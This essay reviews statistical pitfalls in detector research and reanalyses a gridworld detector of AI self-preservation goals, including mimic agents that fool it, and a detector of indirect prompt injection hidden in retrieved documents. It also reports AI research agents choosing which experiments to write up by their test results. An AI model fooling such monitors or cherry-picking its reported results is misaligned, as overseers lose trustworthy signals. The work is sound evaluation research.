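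Ewald warned in 2006 that choosing cut-offs after seeing the data had introduced bias into diagnostic research. Two years later, in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues examined how large the bias is and how to reduce it. Both belong to a line of work that used simulated test scores and found that cut-offs tuned to the data exaggerate accuracy, especially in small samples.

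Results from real patients' scores are similar. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies of a common depression questionnaire and treated their 44,503 participants as a complete population. The best cut-off in that population was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and picked the best cut-off in each sample, as if it were a separate study.

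| Participants per simulated study | Sensitivity overstated by, tuned cut-off | Error in sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Specificity stayed within one point of the true value throughout. Only about 10% of participants had major depression, so a study of 100 people had around ten positive cases, and it is much easier to fit a cut-off to ten people than to ninety. The chosen cut-offs also varied widely, from 2 to 21 in studies of 100 people.

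A bias of six points may seem small beside the figures for noise. The bias is limited because the questionnaire works, so only a fairly narrow range of cut-offs gives good results in any sample, and luck has less effect. Tuning raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by 3.5 points in the studies of 100 people. It would have raised that average by about 10 points for a useless questionnaire scored in a known direction, according to the large-sample formula.

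The comparison in the table also understates the problem somewhat. Levis and colleagues measured the gap between a study's reported accuracy and the accuracy of the population's best cut-off. If a study chose a cut-off of 14, that cut-off would be less accurate on new patients than the best one, so the study's overstatement would be larger than the measured gap.

Researchers can easily mistake this instability for a real difference between populations. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression screening, 76% of which found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for the population they had studied. But the simulated studies produced widely varying cut-offs from samples of a single population. If a detector seems to need a different threshold in each gridworld, sampling variation may also be the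 reason.

Despite decades of warnings, researchers still frequently derive and evaluate thresholds on the same data, according to *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025). Reviewers who grade studies for bias often rate such work as low risk because they take a stated threshold as proof that it was chosen in advance, even though the reported value would look the same if it had been chosen last.

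### Eight kinds of leakage

Tuning a threshold on the test data is a form of data leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answer that arises from how the data were collected, sampled or processed. This relationship is absent from the cases the scientific claim is about, so the reported performance is usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, and the right-hand column below applies each to a toy task.

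| Type of leakage | What it could look like in a detector experiment |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Tuning the threshold on 60 runs and reporting accuracy on the same 60 |
| Processing training and test data together | Rescaling an entropy by its average over all runs, including the test runs |
| Selecting features on training and test data | Choosing the attention head that best ranks the test prompts |
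| Duplicates | Reusing a random seed, so that "new" runs repeat old ones |
| Illegitimate features | Including a signal that only one class of agent can receive |
| Temporal leakage | Testing a forecast on runs recorded before the training runs |
| Training and test cases that depend on each other | Drawing both from the same scripted agent |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out agents whose goals are ambiguous |

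Their example of an illegitimate feature is whether a patient took drugs for high blood pressure, which one model used to predict high blood pressure. For sampling bias, they cite a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Toy tasks have no borderline cases unless the experimenter adds them.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews documenting leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They have since kept a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which included 648 papers in 30 fields when last updated in May 2024. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suspect that about 650 is "a vast underestimate". Most reviews cover only the papers, so they miss errors that only the code would reveal. The count can't be used to estimate the overall rate of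 leakage, because the reviews are not a random sample of science.

Kapoor and Narayanan studied something close to a spurious win in political science, where researchers had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. They examined 12 papers and found leakage in all four that compared the two kinds of model. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models.

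### Leaks that survive a formal split

Information can leak from a test set even when a paper reports holding it out. The split protects the result only if the researchers make every choice, including the threshold, without using the test data.

The most common difficulty in toy tasks is that the training and test runs come from the same simulator. If an agent follows fixed rules and the experimenter resets the random seed before generating the test runs, those runs may be exact copies of the training runs. A classifier that has memorised its training data then gets every copy right. If 60% of the test runs are copies and it gets half of the rest right by guessing, its accuracy is 80%.

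Changing the seed removes the copies but not the pseudoreplication, because both sets of runs still come from the same two programs. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in a study of tissue images, which made a claim about new patients but had different images of the same patient in its training and test sets. They add that such dependence is harmless if the claim is about cases that depend on each other in the same way. Here, that would be a claim about further runs of the same two programs.

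Thresholds can also carry over information from earlier exploratory runs. Suppose a researcher tunes a threshold for a score that is pure noise on 50 agents per class, then evaluates it on 30 of those 50 in each class. The expected accuracy is about 58%, even though the threshold stays fixed during the evaluation. It falls to 54% if only half of the evaluation cases were used for tuning, and to 50% if none were.

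Altman took two of his detector's cut-offs from an exploratory pass over the first 50 samples per class. He states that he fixed all the cut-offs before the evaluation and did not tune them on the held-out set. If the exploratory samples and the held-out set share no runs, no held-out run influenced the cut-offs. But both sets came from the same kind of agent and grid, so the cut-offs may fit peculiarities of that setting.

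Finally, a researcher may train every version of a detector properly and then use the test results to choose which version to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both did this. These systems use language models to run experiments and write papers without human help. Luo and colleagues gave them an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in their training data.

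Neither system used the test data to train its models. But when choosing which experiments to write up, both favoured those with strong test results, even if they had done poorly on the training or validation data. Someone reading the paper would see a correct data split and no sign of this selection.

Luo and colleagues also measured how hard such problems are to spot by having a language model audit the systems' work for methodological flaws. Its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. Machines wrote these papers, but the same selection can go unnoticed in a human researcher's paper.

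### What AUROC removes and what it leaves

The arithmetic in the first table does not apply to AUROC. If the researcher fixed the score's direction in advance, a noise score has an average AUROC of 0.5 at any sample size.

If the researcher can flip a noise score's sign after seeing the results, its average AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 with 30 cases per class and 0.61 with 10. Choosing the best of many scores raises the average much more. With 30 cases per class, the AUROC of a noise score has a standard deviation of 0.075, so the best of 32 independent noise scores, one for each layer of a medium-sized language model, averages about 0.66.

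Attention heads offer far more options, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 to choose from. If all of them were independent noise, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.74 on 30 cases per class, or 0.76 if the researcher could also reverse a head's scores. Real heads are correlated, which lowers these figures, but a researcher who reports the best head on the test set has no simple way to know by how much. On fresh prompts, a noise head chosen this way would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

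Anyone who deploys a detector must still set a threshold somewhere, so accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance is worth reporting alongside AUROC.

### Nested validation and frozen thresholds

Nested validation lets a researcher tune a detector and test it on the same small dataset without leakage. It uses two loops, one inside the other. With 30 survival-seekers and 30 reward-seekers, it might run as follows:

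1. Divide the 60 agents into five groups of 12, with six from each class, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 48 into four smaller groups. Train each candidate version of the detector on three of them and score it on the fourth, rotating until every group has served once.
3. Pick the version with the best average score, including its sign, layer and threshold, and retrain it on all 48 agents.
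4. Test it once on the 12 agents set aside.
5. Repeat the whole process with each of the other four groups set aside, and average the five results.

The 12 agents in the outer group don't influence any choice, so a score that is only noise averages about 50% on them. Each round may pick a different layer or threshold, so the final figure measures how well the whole procedure works, including how it makes those choices, rather than how well any one detector works.

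The researcher must settle the list of candidates before seeing the outer results. If they add a new measure after a disappointing score and rerun everything, the test results have influenced the choice of measure. Herrmann and colleagues describe a similar problem across whole fields, in which researchers overfit to a benchmark by designing method after method around it.

The groups must also match the true unit of the experiment. If the claim is about new agents, all runs of one program have to go in the same group. An experiment with only one program per class cannot do this, because setting aside the only survival-seeker leaves none to train on.

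Someone might object that five tests on 12 agents each give a very noisy estimate, and that holding data back is wasteful when there is so little. In medicine, where each case requires a patient, this is a serious drawback. Levis and colleagues suggest that medical researchers report accuracy at every possible cut-off and consider bootstrapping, which estimates the bias by repeatedly resampling the data. In a gridworld, the easiest remedy is to generate a large new test set.

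A stricter test freezes the whole detector and applies it in a new environment. Suppose survival-seekers score between 0.6 and 0.9 on a small grid, reward-seekers score between 0.1 and 0.4, and the researcher fixes the threshold at 0.5. On a larger grid, every score drops by 0.45. The AUROC is still 1, but every survival-seeker now scores below the threshold, so the detector's accuracy is 50%.

Reporting both numbers shows that the ranking transferred but the threshold did not. Conventional methods can also fail to transfer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia-detection models that worked on images from one hospital but not on those from another, because the hospitals produced the images in subtly different ways.

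The researcher could restore 100% accuracy on the larger grid by moving the threshold to 0.05 and then report that the detector works in both environments. But choosing that threshold requires labelled survival-seekers and reward-seekers from the new environment, which someone using the detector outside a toy task would not have.

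## A quantum-inspired detector of self-preservation, examined step by step

The records left by Altman's two kinds of agent differ too much to be explained by chance, but the entropy in his Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol (UCIP) may reflect something much simpler than a survival goal. The paper's equations and tables provide most of the evidence needed to tell whether it does.

### The agents and their records

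The agents live on a ten-by-ten grid with walls around the edge, a goal cell and a trap that shuts them down. At each step they move north, south, east or west. Altman defines the two main classes by what they maximise:

$$\text{survival-seeker: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right] \qquad \text{reward-seeker: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

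The survival-seeker adds up the steps on which it is alive, and the reward-seeker adds up its rewards r. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less in both sums. Altman also includes agents that move at random and three kinds of agent designed to fool the detector: mimics, agents with highly disordered behaviour, and agents that move in cycles.

Each run lasts 100 steps. At every step the record holds seven numbers: the agent's two coordinates, its action, its reward, a safety signal, its proximity to the goal, and a flag for whether it is alive.

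These features probably come close to revealing which agent is which, because only the reward-seeker has a reason to head for the goal. If the two agents walk to different places, the experiment doesn't test the problem that motivates the paper, which is indistinguishable behaviour.

The detector searches for hidden structure in a separate model, which the experimenter trains on the agents' records, and never examines the inside of the agents themselves. Altman considers this an advantage because the method could work on systems whose internals are inaccessible. It also makes the score a function of the agents' behaviour.

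### From a record to an entropy

The separate model is a quantum Boltzmann machine. An ordinary Boltzmann machine is a network of two-state units that learns to give low energy to patterns that are common in its data. Its visible units hold the data, and its hidden units capture regularities in it. In *Quantum Boltzmann Machine*, Amin, Andriyash and colleagues (2016) proposed a version based on a quantum system in a transverse field, which lets each unit be in a blend of its two states. Altman uses "quantum" to refer only to the mathematics.

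His machine has seven visible units, one per feature, and eight hidden units. To score a record, he reduces each feature to one of two values, feeds the result v into the trained machine and computes the energy function, or Hamiltonian, of the hidden units:

$$H(v) = -\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j - \Gamma\sum_j \sigma^x_j, \qquad a_j(v) = \sum_i W_{ij}v_i + c_j$$

The number a_j is the total input to hidden unit j, calculated from the learned weights W and the unit's own bias c_j. The operator h_j gives the unit's state, and Γ is the strength of the transverse field, which Altman sets to 0.5. The operator σ^x flips a unit from one state to the other. From H he computes the density matrix of the hidden units at inverse temperature β = 1:

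$$\rho(v) = \frac{e^{-\beta H(v)}}{\text{Tr}\,e^{-\beta H(v)}}$$

He then splits the eight hidden units into two halves of four and calculates the von Neumann entropy of the first half, which he calls the entanglement entropy. He hypothesizes that a survival goal couples the two halves more strongly and so raises the entropy.

The detector flags an agent as a survival-seeker only if four measures all exceed their thresholds:

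| Measure | What it is | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement entropy | Entropy of the first four hidden units | 1.9657 |
| Mutual information | Information shared by visible and hidden units | 0.3 |
| Eigenmode persistence | Similarity of the main pattern in successive time windows | 0.6507 |
| Perturbation resilience | Stability of that pattern when noise is added | 0.9860 |

Two further filters reject agents with cyclic behaviour. With this rule, Altman reports 100% accuracy and an average entropy 0.381 higher for survival-seekers than for reward-seekers. The AUROC of 1.0 and the p-value below 0.001 each come from a separate rerun that did not reproduce the 0.381 gap, and the main baselines come from another run. The paper's current text explains this, but a reader who sees only the results table might think its figures come from a single experiment.

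### The halves are not coupled

The hypothesis is about coupling between hidden units, but each term in the published Hamiltonian involves only one hidden unit, so no term couples them. Altman does not comment on this, and the conclusions that follow are inferences from his formula.

Because each term acts on one unit only, the Hamiltonian is a sum of eight separate Hamiltonians, H = H₁ + … + H₈. Terms that act on different units commute, so the exponential of the sum is a product of exponentials, and the density matrix is a product too:

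$$\rho(v) = \rho_1(v)\otimes\rho_2(v)\otimes\cdots\otimes\rho_8(v)$$

This is called a product state. It means that, for a given input, the units are statistically independent, as separate coins would be. Ignoring the last four units leaves the first four unchanged, and the entropies of independent parts add up:

$$S_{\text{ent}}(v) = S(\rho_1)+S(\rho_2)+S(\rho_3)+S(\rho_4)$$

So the "entanglement entropy" is the sum of four single-unit entropies. The usual measure of total correlation between two halves is their mutual information, which is the sum of the halves' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. Here the mutual information is exactly zero for every agent and every set of weights.

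It's easy to work out the entropy of one unit. If its two states have the values +1 and −1, its Hamiltonian is a two-by-two matrix with eigenvalues of plus and minus E, where

$$E = \sqrt{a^2+\Gamma^2}$$

The two eigenvalues of its density matrix are then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta E}} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-p$$

With no input, E is 0.5 and p is 0.73, so the entropy is 0.58 nats. With an input of 1, E rises to 1.12 and p to 0.90, and the entropy falls to 0.32 nats. A strong input pushes the unit towards one state and leaves less uncertainty. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the transverse field switched off, which makes the machine an ordinary classical one.

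| Input to the unit (a) | Entropy of one unit, Γ = 0.5 | Sum over four such units | Entropy of one unit, Γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 2.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.98 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

A high score therefore means the record drives the first four hidden units only weakly. The threshold of 1.9657 corresponds to an input of about 0.51 to each of the four units. The transverse field, the only quantum component, lowers the entropy somewhat but leaves the shape of the relationship much the same.

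Altman says he uses "entanglement" as shorthand for non-separability, meaning that the hidden state does not split into independent parts. This is a reasonable way to avoid claiming that a gridworld contains quantum physics, but the published state is a product state, which does split into independent parts. He also compares entanglement to integrated information, saying that both measure resistance to decomposition, but the published state has no such resistance.

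Two hidden units in the machine can be linked through a visible unit they both respond to, but only while that visible unit is free to vary. The formula fixes the visible units at their observed values, which removes the link. The same property is well known in the classical restricted Boltzmann machine, whose hidden units are independent once the visible units are known.

The released code might differ from the formula. For example, it might average the density matrices from all 100 steps before computing an entropy. The two halves of the averaged state could then be correlated, because the inputs to both vary over time, but they would not be entangled, because a mixture of product states never contains entanglement. Anyone with the code can check by computing the mutual information between the two halves, which will be zero if the code follows the paper.

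The published numbers are at least consistent with the formula. With eight hidden units, the first half has four units and a maximum of 2.33 nats, and the highest average in the paper is 2.26. With four hidden units, the first half has two units and a maximum of 1.16 nats, and the averages are 0.84 and 0.80.

### How a trivial feature can produce the gap

The machine reduces each of the seven features to two values, so it can receive only 2^7, or 128, different inputs. Once trained, it works as a lookup table that assigns an entropy to each of these patterns. A count of how often each pattern occurs in a record would contain all the information the entropy uses.

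Suppose one of the first four hidden units responds only to a "near the goal" flag, with an input of 1 when the flag is on and 0 when it is off. Reward-seekers spend 80% of their steps near the goal and survival-seekers spend 10%. The unit's entropy, averaged over the steps, is 0.37 for reward-seekers and 0.56 for survival-seekers. If a second unit does the same and the other two don't distinguish the classes, the total entropy gap between the classes is 0.37. This is almost the same as the headline gap of 0.381, even though the two units respond only to whether the agent is near the goal. Without the transverse field, the gap would be 0.46.

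This example shows that a gap of the reported size and direction can arise without a survival goal or any coupling between the halves. Its weights and percentages are invented, so it doesn't establish that Altman's machine works this way.

The product form also makes the exact entropy easy to calculate for larger machines. Under the published Hamiltonian the hidden units are independent, so the exact entropy for 20 of them requires only ten small calculations like the ones above, and it would not generally be zero. Altman, however, reports that exact calculation becomes intractable beyond about ten hidden units, because the size of the density matrix doubles with each unit. Above that size he uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the units as independent, and the entropy falls to zero. He concludes that larger machines will need better approximations. An approximation that gave each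 unit a definite (pure) state would produce zeros like those in the paper, whatever the agents did.

### What the baselines show

The paper's main comparison covers the first three models below. Altman adds the other two in *Persistence Signal Detector (UCIP)*, the README of his code repository.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Boltzmann machine | 100% | 1.0 | 0.381 |
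| Classical restricted Boltzmann machine | 50% | 0.000 | −0.083 |
| Autoencoder | 71.7% | 0.646 | about 0.001 |
| Variational autoencoder | 63.3% | 0.613 | −0.007 |
| Principal component analysis | 50.0% | 0.471 | −0.024 |

The classical Boltzmann machine is the quantum one with the transverse field set to zero, so it is the most informative baseline. Its AUROC of 0.000, which Altman counts as a failure, is a perfect ranking in reverse. The accuracies in the table fit a test on 60 records (43 out of 60 is 71.7%), which would give 900 pairs of one survival-seeker and one reward-seeker. If so, an AUROC that rounds to 0.000 means that the survival-seeker scored lower in every pair.

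Flipping the sign and resetting the threshold would give the classical machine 100% accuracy. That figure would not be a valid test result, because both changes would be chosen using the test data, but the reverse ranking is far too regular to be luck. A model with no quantum term can therefore detect a difference between the records perfectly, which contradicts the paper's statement that all the classical models fail to separate the classes.

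Altman also ran a baseline experiment with 100 records per class. Its results table gives each gap's units, which differ from model to model.

| Model | Quantity compared between classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum Boltzmann machine | Von Neumann entropy | 0.2411 |
| Classical restricted Boltzmann machine | Average hidden activation | −0.0518 |
| Autoencoder | Average bottleneck activation | −0.0007 |
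| Variational autoencoder | Average latent mean | −0.0176 |
| Principal component analysis | Average projection | −0.7601 |

He counts a model as successful only if its gap is positive. For an entropy, this is a real prediction, because the hypothesis is that survival-seekers should have more of it. For the other quantities, the sign is arbitrary. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. Each direction can equally well be reversed, and reversing them all would turn −0.7601 into +0.7601. In a Boltzmann machine, swapping the names of a hidden unit's two states and reversing that unit's weights doesn't change how the machine models the data.

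We also can't tell from the sizes of the gaps which model separates the classes best, because the table doesn't show how much records vary within a class. A gap of 0.76 is large if records in the same class differ by 0.1, but small if they differ by 5. An AUROC for each model would have made the models comparable.

The comparison between the two Boltzmann machines is also flawed because it both removes the transverse field and replaces the entropy with an average activation. The classical machine's hidden units have an entropy too, as the Γ = 0 column above shows. Computing the entropy for both machines would isolate the effect of the quantum term, but neither the paper nor the README lists that comparison.

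Averaging activations is also a weak way to use a model. If four hidden units are more active for survival-seekers and four are less active, the average hides both differences. The paper's check with DistilGPT2, a small language model, used a similar method. Altman wrote each record out as text, passed it through the model and averaged its activations. He describes the resulting gap of −0.011 as a null result for a model without task-specific training, not as evidence against transformers in general. A linear probe tested on held-out records would have been a stronger check.

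The baselines are meant to test whether any compressed representation would separate the classes. But the autoencoder's bottleneck has eight units and each step of the record has only seven features, so the autoencoder does not have to compress the data.

Neither the paper nor the README includes the most obvious baseline, a classifier on the raw features. It could be as simple as logistic regression on each record's average reward, average proximity to the goal and share of steps alive. If such a classifier failed on new runs, Altman would have much better evidence that his detector finds something subtle.

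### A cut-off that depends on the training run

The entropy threshold of 1.9657 has a fixed meaning only if entropies from different experiments are on the same scale, and the paper's averages suggest they are not.

| Experiment | Survival-seekers | Reward-seekers | Averages above 1.9657 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-size test, eight hidden units | 1.955 | 1.918 | Neither |
| Goal-weighting test, two extremes | 0.835 | 0.596 | Neither |
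| One-dimensional corridor | 2.225 | 2.260 | Both |

In the goal-weighting test, agents that valued only survival had an average entropy about three standard deviations below the threshold, so the rule would have missed nearly all of them. In the corridor, every class of agent passed the entropy criterion by a wide margin, including agents that moved at random. Average entropies in these experiments differ by up to 1.7, more than four times the headline gap.

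Differences in training could easily have this effect, because the entropy depends on how strongly the records drive the hidden units, which depends on the learned weights. Freezing the threshold prevents leakage, but the threshold is of little use if each newly trained machine produces entropies on a different scale.

Altman also applied the grid-trained machine, without retraining, to a corridor of 50 positions with a safe zone at one end and a fatal zone at the other. The gap was −0.035, which he calls near zero and reports as a failure to generalise. But the scores within each class varied even less, with standard deviations of 0.0197 for survival-seekers and 0.0062 for reward-seekers.

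If the scores are roughly normal, the AUROC follows from the two averages μ and the two standard deviations σ:

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

In this formula, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not integrated information. The corridor figures give an AUROC of about 0.05, nearly a perfect ranking in reverse. So the survival-seekers' advantage did disappear, but a strong difference in the opposite direction replaced it. We would expect this reversal if the entropy tracks positions or rewards that happen to differ between the classes in each environment. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that survival goals always raise the entropy.

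Altman states at the outset that his framework fails if there is no gap under controlled conditions. He attributes the corridor result to a limit of the trained machine and concludes that each new domain requires retraining. Retraining might restore a positive gap, but the detector would then need labelled agents in every new domain.

On larger grids, the gap shrinks from 0.863 at ten by ten to 0.232 at twenty by twenty and 0.0025 at fifty by fifty. Altman suggests that seven features can't describe such a large space. Another possible explanation is travel time. Crossing from corner to corner takes 18 moves on a ten-by-ten grid and 98 on a fifty-by-fifty grid. If runs still last 100 steps, a reward-seeker may spend most of a run getting to the goal, and both kinds of agent will collect little reward and spend little time near the goal. Comparing the raw features at each grid size would show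 whether the trivial differences shrink along with the entropy gap.

The signal held up better when Altman gave the agents memories of up to ten steps. The gap never fell below 0.617 in that test.

### A correlation between averages

A binary test can succeed because of any difference between the two scripted programs it compares. Altman also looked for a graded relationship by creating agents with a continuation weight α, which runs from 0 (reward only) to 1 (survival only) in steps of 0.1. He generated 20 runs at each of the 11 values and found a correlation of 0.934 between α and the entropy. He calls this his strongest quantitative evidence that the entropy reflects a continuous property.

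This is a better test than the comparison of two classes, and entropy does tend to rise with α. But the figure of 0.934 describes 11 averages, each of which smooths out the differences among 20 runs. The paper's table also gives the standard deviation within each group, so we can estimate the correlation for single runs. The 11 averages have a variance of 0.0104. Runs at the same α have an average variance of 0.1212, nearly twelve times as much, which makes a total of about 0.1317. The correlation for individual runs is then

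$$r \approx 0.934\times\sqrt{\frac{0.0104}{0.1317}} \approx 0.26$$

The weight α therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in entropy between runs, compared with 87% of the variation between averages. Both figures are valid, but a detector has to judge individual agents. It would need to average 20 runs of each agent to reach a correlation near 0.934.

The two ends of the sweep lead to the same conclusion. The average entropy was 0.596 at α = 0 and 0.835 at α = 1, with standard deviations of 0.248 and 0.367. By the formula above, these values imply an AUROC of about 0.7. The agents at the two ends have the same goals as the two main classes, which the detector ranked perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the scores are far from normally distributed, the true AUROC at the ends could differ somewhat from 0.7, but it could hardly be 1, because the gap between the averages is small compared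 with the spread.

One likely reason is that the main experiment compares two separately written programs, which can differ in many ways besides their goals. The sweep comes closer to varying only the goal, and most of the separation disappears. Differences in training could also contribute. Scoring both sets of agents with one trained machine would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Mimics and other controls

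The test with mimics is closest to the problem that motivates the protocol, because mimics behave like survival-seekers without sharing their goal. Altman varied the degree of mimicry from 0.5 to 0.9 and set 0.25 as the highest acceptable false-positive rate.

| Degree of mimicry | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |

The detector wrongly flagged more than half of the mimics on average. It also flagged 40% of the agents with highly disordered behaviour. Altman points out that the mimicry rates do not rise or fall steadily. All of them are multiples of 0.05, which would fit 20 mimics per setting. If so, the five rates are compatible with a single true rate of 56% (a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.15), and the differences between them may be due to chance.

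Altman proposes adding a criterion designed to catch mimics. It could help detect imperfect mimics, whose records still differ from those of real survival-seekers, but not a perfect one, whose record would be identical.

Two secondary measures also fail to single out survival-seekers. One compares the machine's hidden state with and without an imposed threat of shutdown. Before the event, the average divergence was 0.474 for survival-seekers, 0.356 for reward-seekers and 0.558 for agents that moved at random. Because the random agents scored highest, the gap between the other two classes is weak evidence that survival-seekers anticipate the threat. The other measure is how well one agent's hidden pattern predicts another's. It was about zero within both main classes and 0.259 among random agents. Altman says the zeros could mean that each agent represents its goal in its own way, but could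 equally mean that the machine fails to capture what the agents share.

### How the claims changed between versions

Altman posted the paper in March 2026. Its Hugging Face page still shows what appears to be the original abstract, in which Altman reports 100% accuracy, an AUROC of 1.0 and the gap of 0.381 as results of one held-out evaluation. In the current text, Altman attributes these figures to separate runs and adds the 40% false-positive rate and the partial resistance to mimicry to the abstract. These changes make the paper more accurate, but Altman still presents the three figures together in the README as results on the held-out data.

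The original abstract said that only the quantum machine achieved a positive gap, and the current one changes this to a "material positive" gap. The autoencoder baseline also had a positive gap, about 0.001, in the main comparison, so the original wording was not quite right. The new wording still relies on the sign of quantities whose sign is arbitrary.

The claims about consciousness became broader. The original abstract ended by stating that the protocol does not detect consciousness or subjective experience. The current abstract replaces that statement with the claim that the measurement "opens a concrete path for model welfare assessment", meaning the assessment of whether an AI system has interests that matter morally. Altman says later in the paper that any link between the entropy and morally relevant states remains an open question. But the argument for such a link rests on non-separability,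 which the published formula does not measure.

### Altman's case and the missing replication

Altman presents the work as a bounded proof of concept and says it is not ready for deployment. He lists the failed transfer, the shrinking gap on large grids and the false alarms on mimics as limitations, and he marks several results "FAIL" in his tables. The reanalysis above relies on the standard deviations he reports in those tables. Without them, nobody could have calculated the correlation for individual runs or noticed the reversal in the corridor.

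He also defends the formalism on practical grounds. A quantum Boltzmann machine defines a proper density matrix, so its entropy is well defined, and he argues that the entropy is useful to the extent that it separates agents with known goals. By that standard, a reliable score that took little compute could be worth having even if it were misnamed and actually tracked the inputs to four hidden units. But it would need to beat simpler methods on new kinds of agent, and the paper contains no such result.

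Altman's reason for looking beyond outward behaviour is easy to accept. On the Hugging Face page, he compares the two kinds of agent to two employees who both fight to keep their jobs, one for love of the work and the other for the bonus. They may look alike until the bonus is withdrawn. But this example distinguishes them by changing the incentive and watching what happens, which doesn't require a density matrix or an entropy.

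Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the protocol. Altman estimates that each experiment takes two to five minutes on an ordinary processor, and he has released the code, settings and stored results. He warns that runs outside the frozen configuration may reproduce the general pattern without matching every number. Someone with the code could compute the mutual information between the halves, the entropy of the classical machine and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the raw features in an afternoon.

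## Topological detectors and the simpler quantities behind them

The entropy in Altman's detector turned out to be a sum of four simple terms. The total length of the simplest barcode in persistent homology is also a familiar quantity, the length of a network of links between points.

### What the simplest barcode computes

Three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 each start as their own cluster. When ε reaches 1, the first two points join and one bar ends. When ε reaches 2, the third point joins them and another bar ends. The remaining cluster never disappears, so analysts usually leave out its bar. The two finite bars have lengths 1 and 2, which add up to 3.

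The minimum spanning tree of a set of points is the shortest set of links that connects them all. Here it links 0 to 1 and 1 to 3, so its total length is also 3. The finite bars and the tree have the same total length for any set of points. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to build the tree, considers links from shortest to longest and keeps each one that joins two separate clusters. A bar ends each time two clusters join, so each finite bar is as long as the link that joins them.

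Any summary of these connected-component bars is therefore a summary of distances. Doubling every distance doubles the length of every bar, even though stretching a space doesn't change its topology.

Loops can distinguish shapes that the link lengths of a minimum spanning tree cannot. The corners of a unit square and four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 both have three finite component bars of length 1, so their trees have the same link lengths, but only the square has a loop. A detector that uses only component bars should be compared with ordinary distances, and one that uses loops should also be compared with the tree's link lengths.

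### Clouds of prompts

Fay and colleagues used both kinds of bar to study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model retrieves. They used activations from six models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on more than 62,000 clean and poisoned inputs. For each layer they drew 64 clouds of 4,096 activations from clean inputs and 64 from poisoned ones, and computed a barcode for each cloud. A logistic regression trained on 70% of the clouds classified the rest perfectly at every layer tested in all six models.

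The linear baselines had a harder task because they classified one activation at a time. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, logistic regression on raw activations reached 87%, and Fay and colleagues conclude that the barcodes generally do better, particularly in early layers. But pooling thousands of activations from one class makes almost any difference between classes easy to detect. If the average value of one neuron differs between the classes by a tenth of a standard deviation, a threshold on that neuron classifies single activations with 52% accuracy. The average of 4,096 independent activations has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so a threshold on the average classifies whole clouds with 99.9% accuracy. A fair baseline would use the average activation in each cloud, or the average distance between its points.

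The training and test clouds must also share many activations, because 64 clouds of 4,096 activations make 262,144 draws per class, about four times the size of the whole dataset. The clouds are therefore closer to repeated measurements of one clean and one poisoned collection than to independent cases. In later layers of Mistral 7B, 30 clouds per class, each with only 100 activations, were also enough for perfect classification. Someone monitoring a deployed model would still have to decide which prompts to pool without knowing which were poisoned.

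In Mistral 7B, the average length of the component bars contributed most to the separation. This is the average link length in the minimum spanning tree, and it was larger for poisoned inputs, meaning that their activations lay farther apart. The activations of poisoned inputs also tended to have fewer loops, which formed at larger scales. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression.

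Greater spread would explain why the loops form later but not, by itself, why there are fewer of them, since stretching a cloud evenly leaves the number of loops unchanged. The loop count may therefore add information, but how much can't be determined from the published classifier, because its features combine both kinds of bar and the two kinds are strongly correlated. An appendix reports that in deeper layers a plain distance measure, the average cosine distance (based on the angle between vectors), was typically larger among poisoned inputs, but Fay and colleagues did not test it as a classifier.

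The spread may also simply reflect more varied text, since the poisoned documents contain extra tasks from several safety benchmarks. Clean documents with harmless extra tasks would be a useful control.

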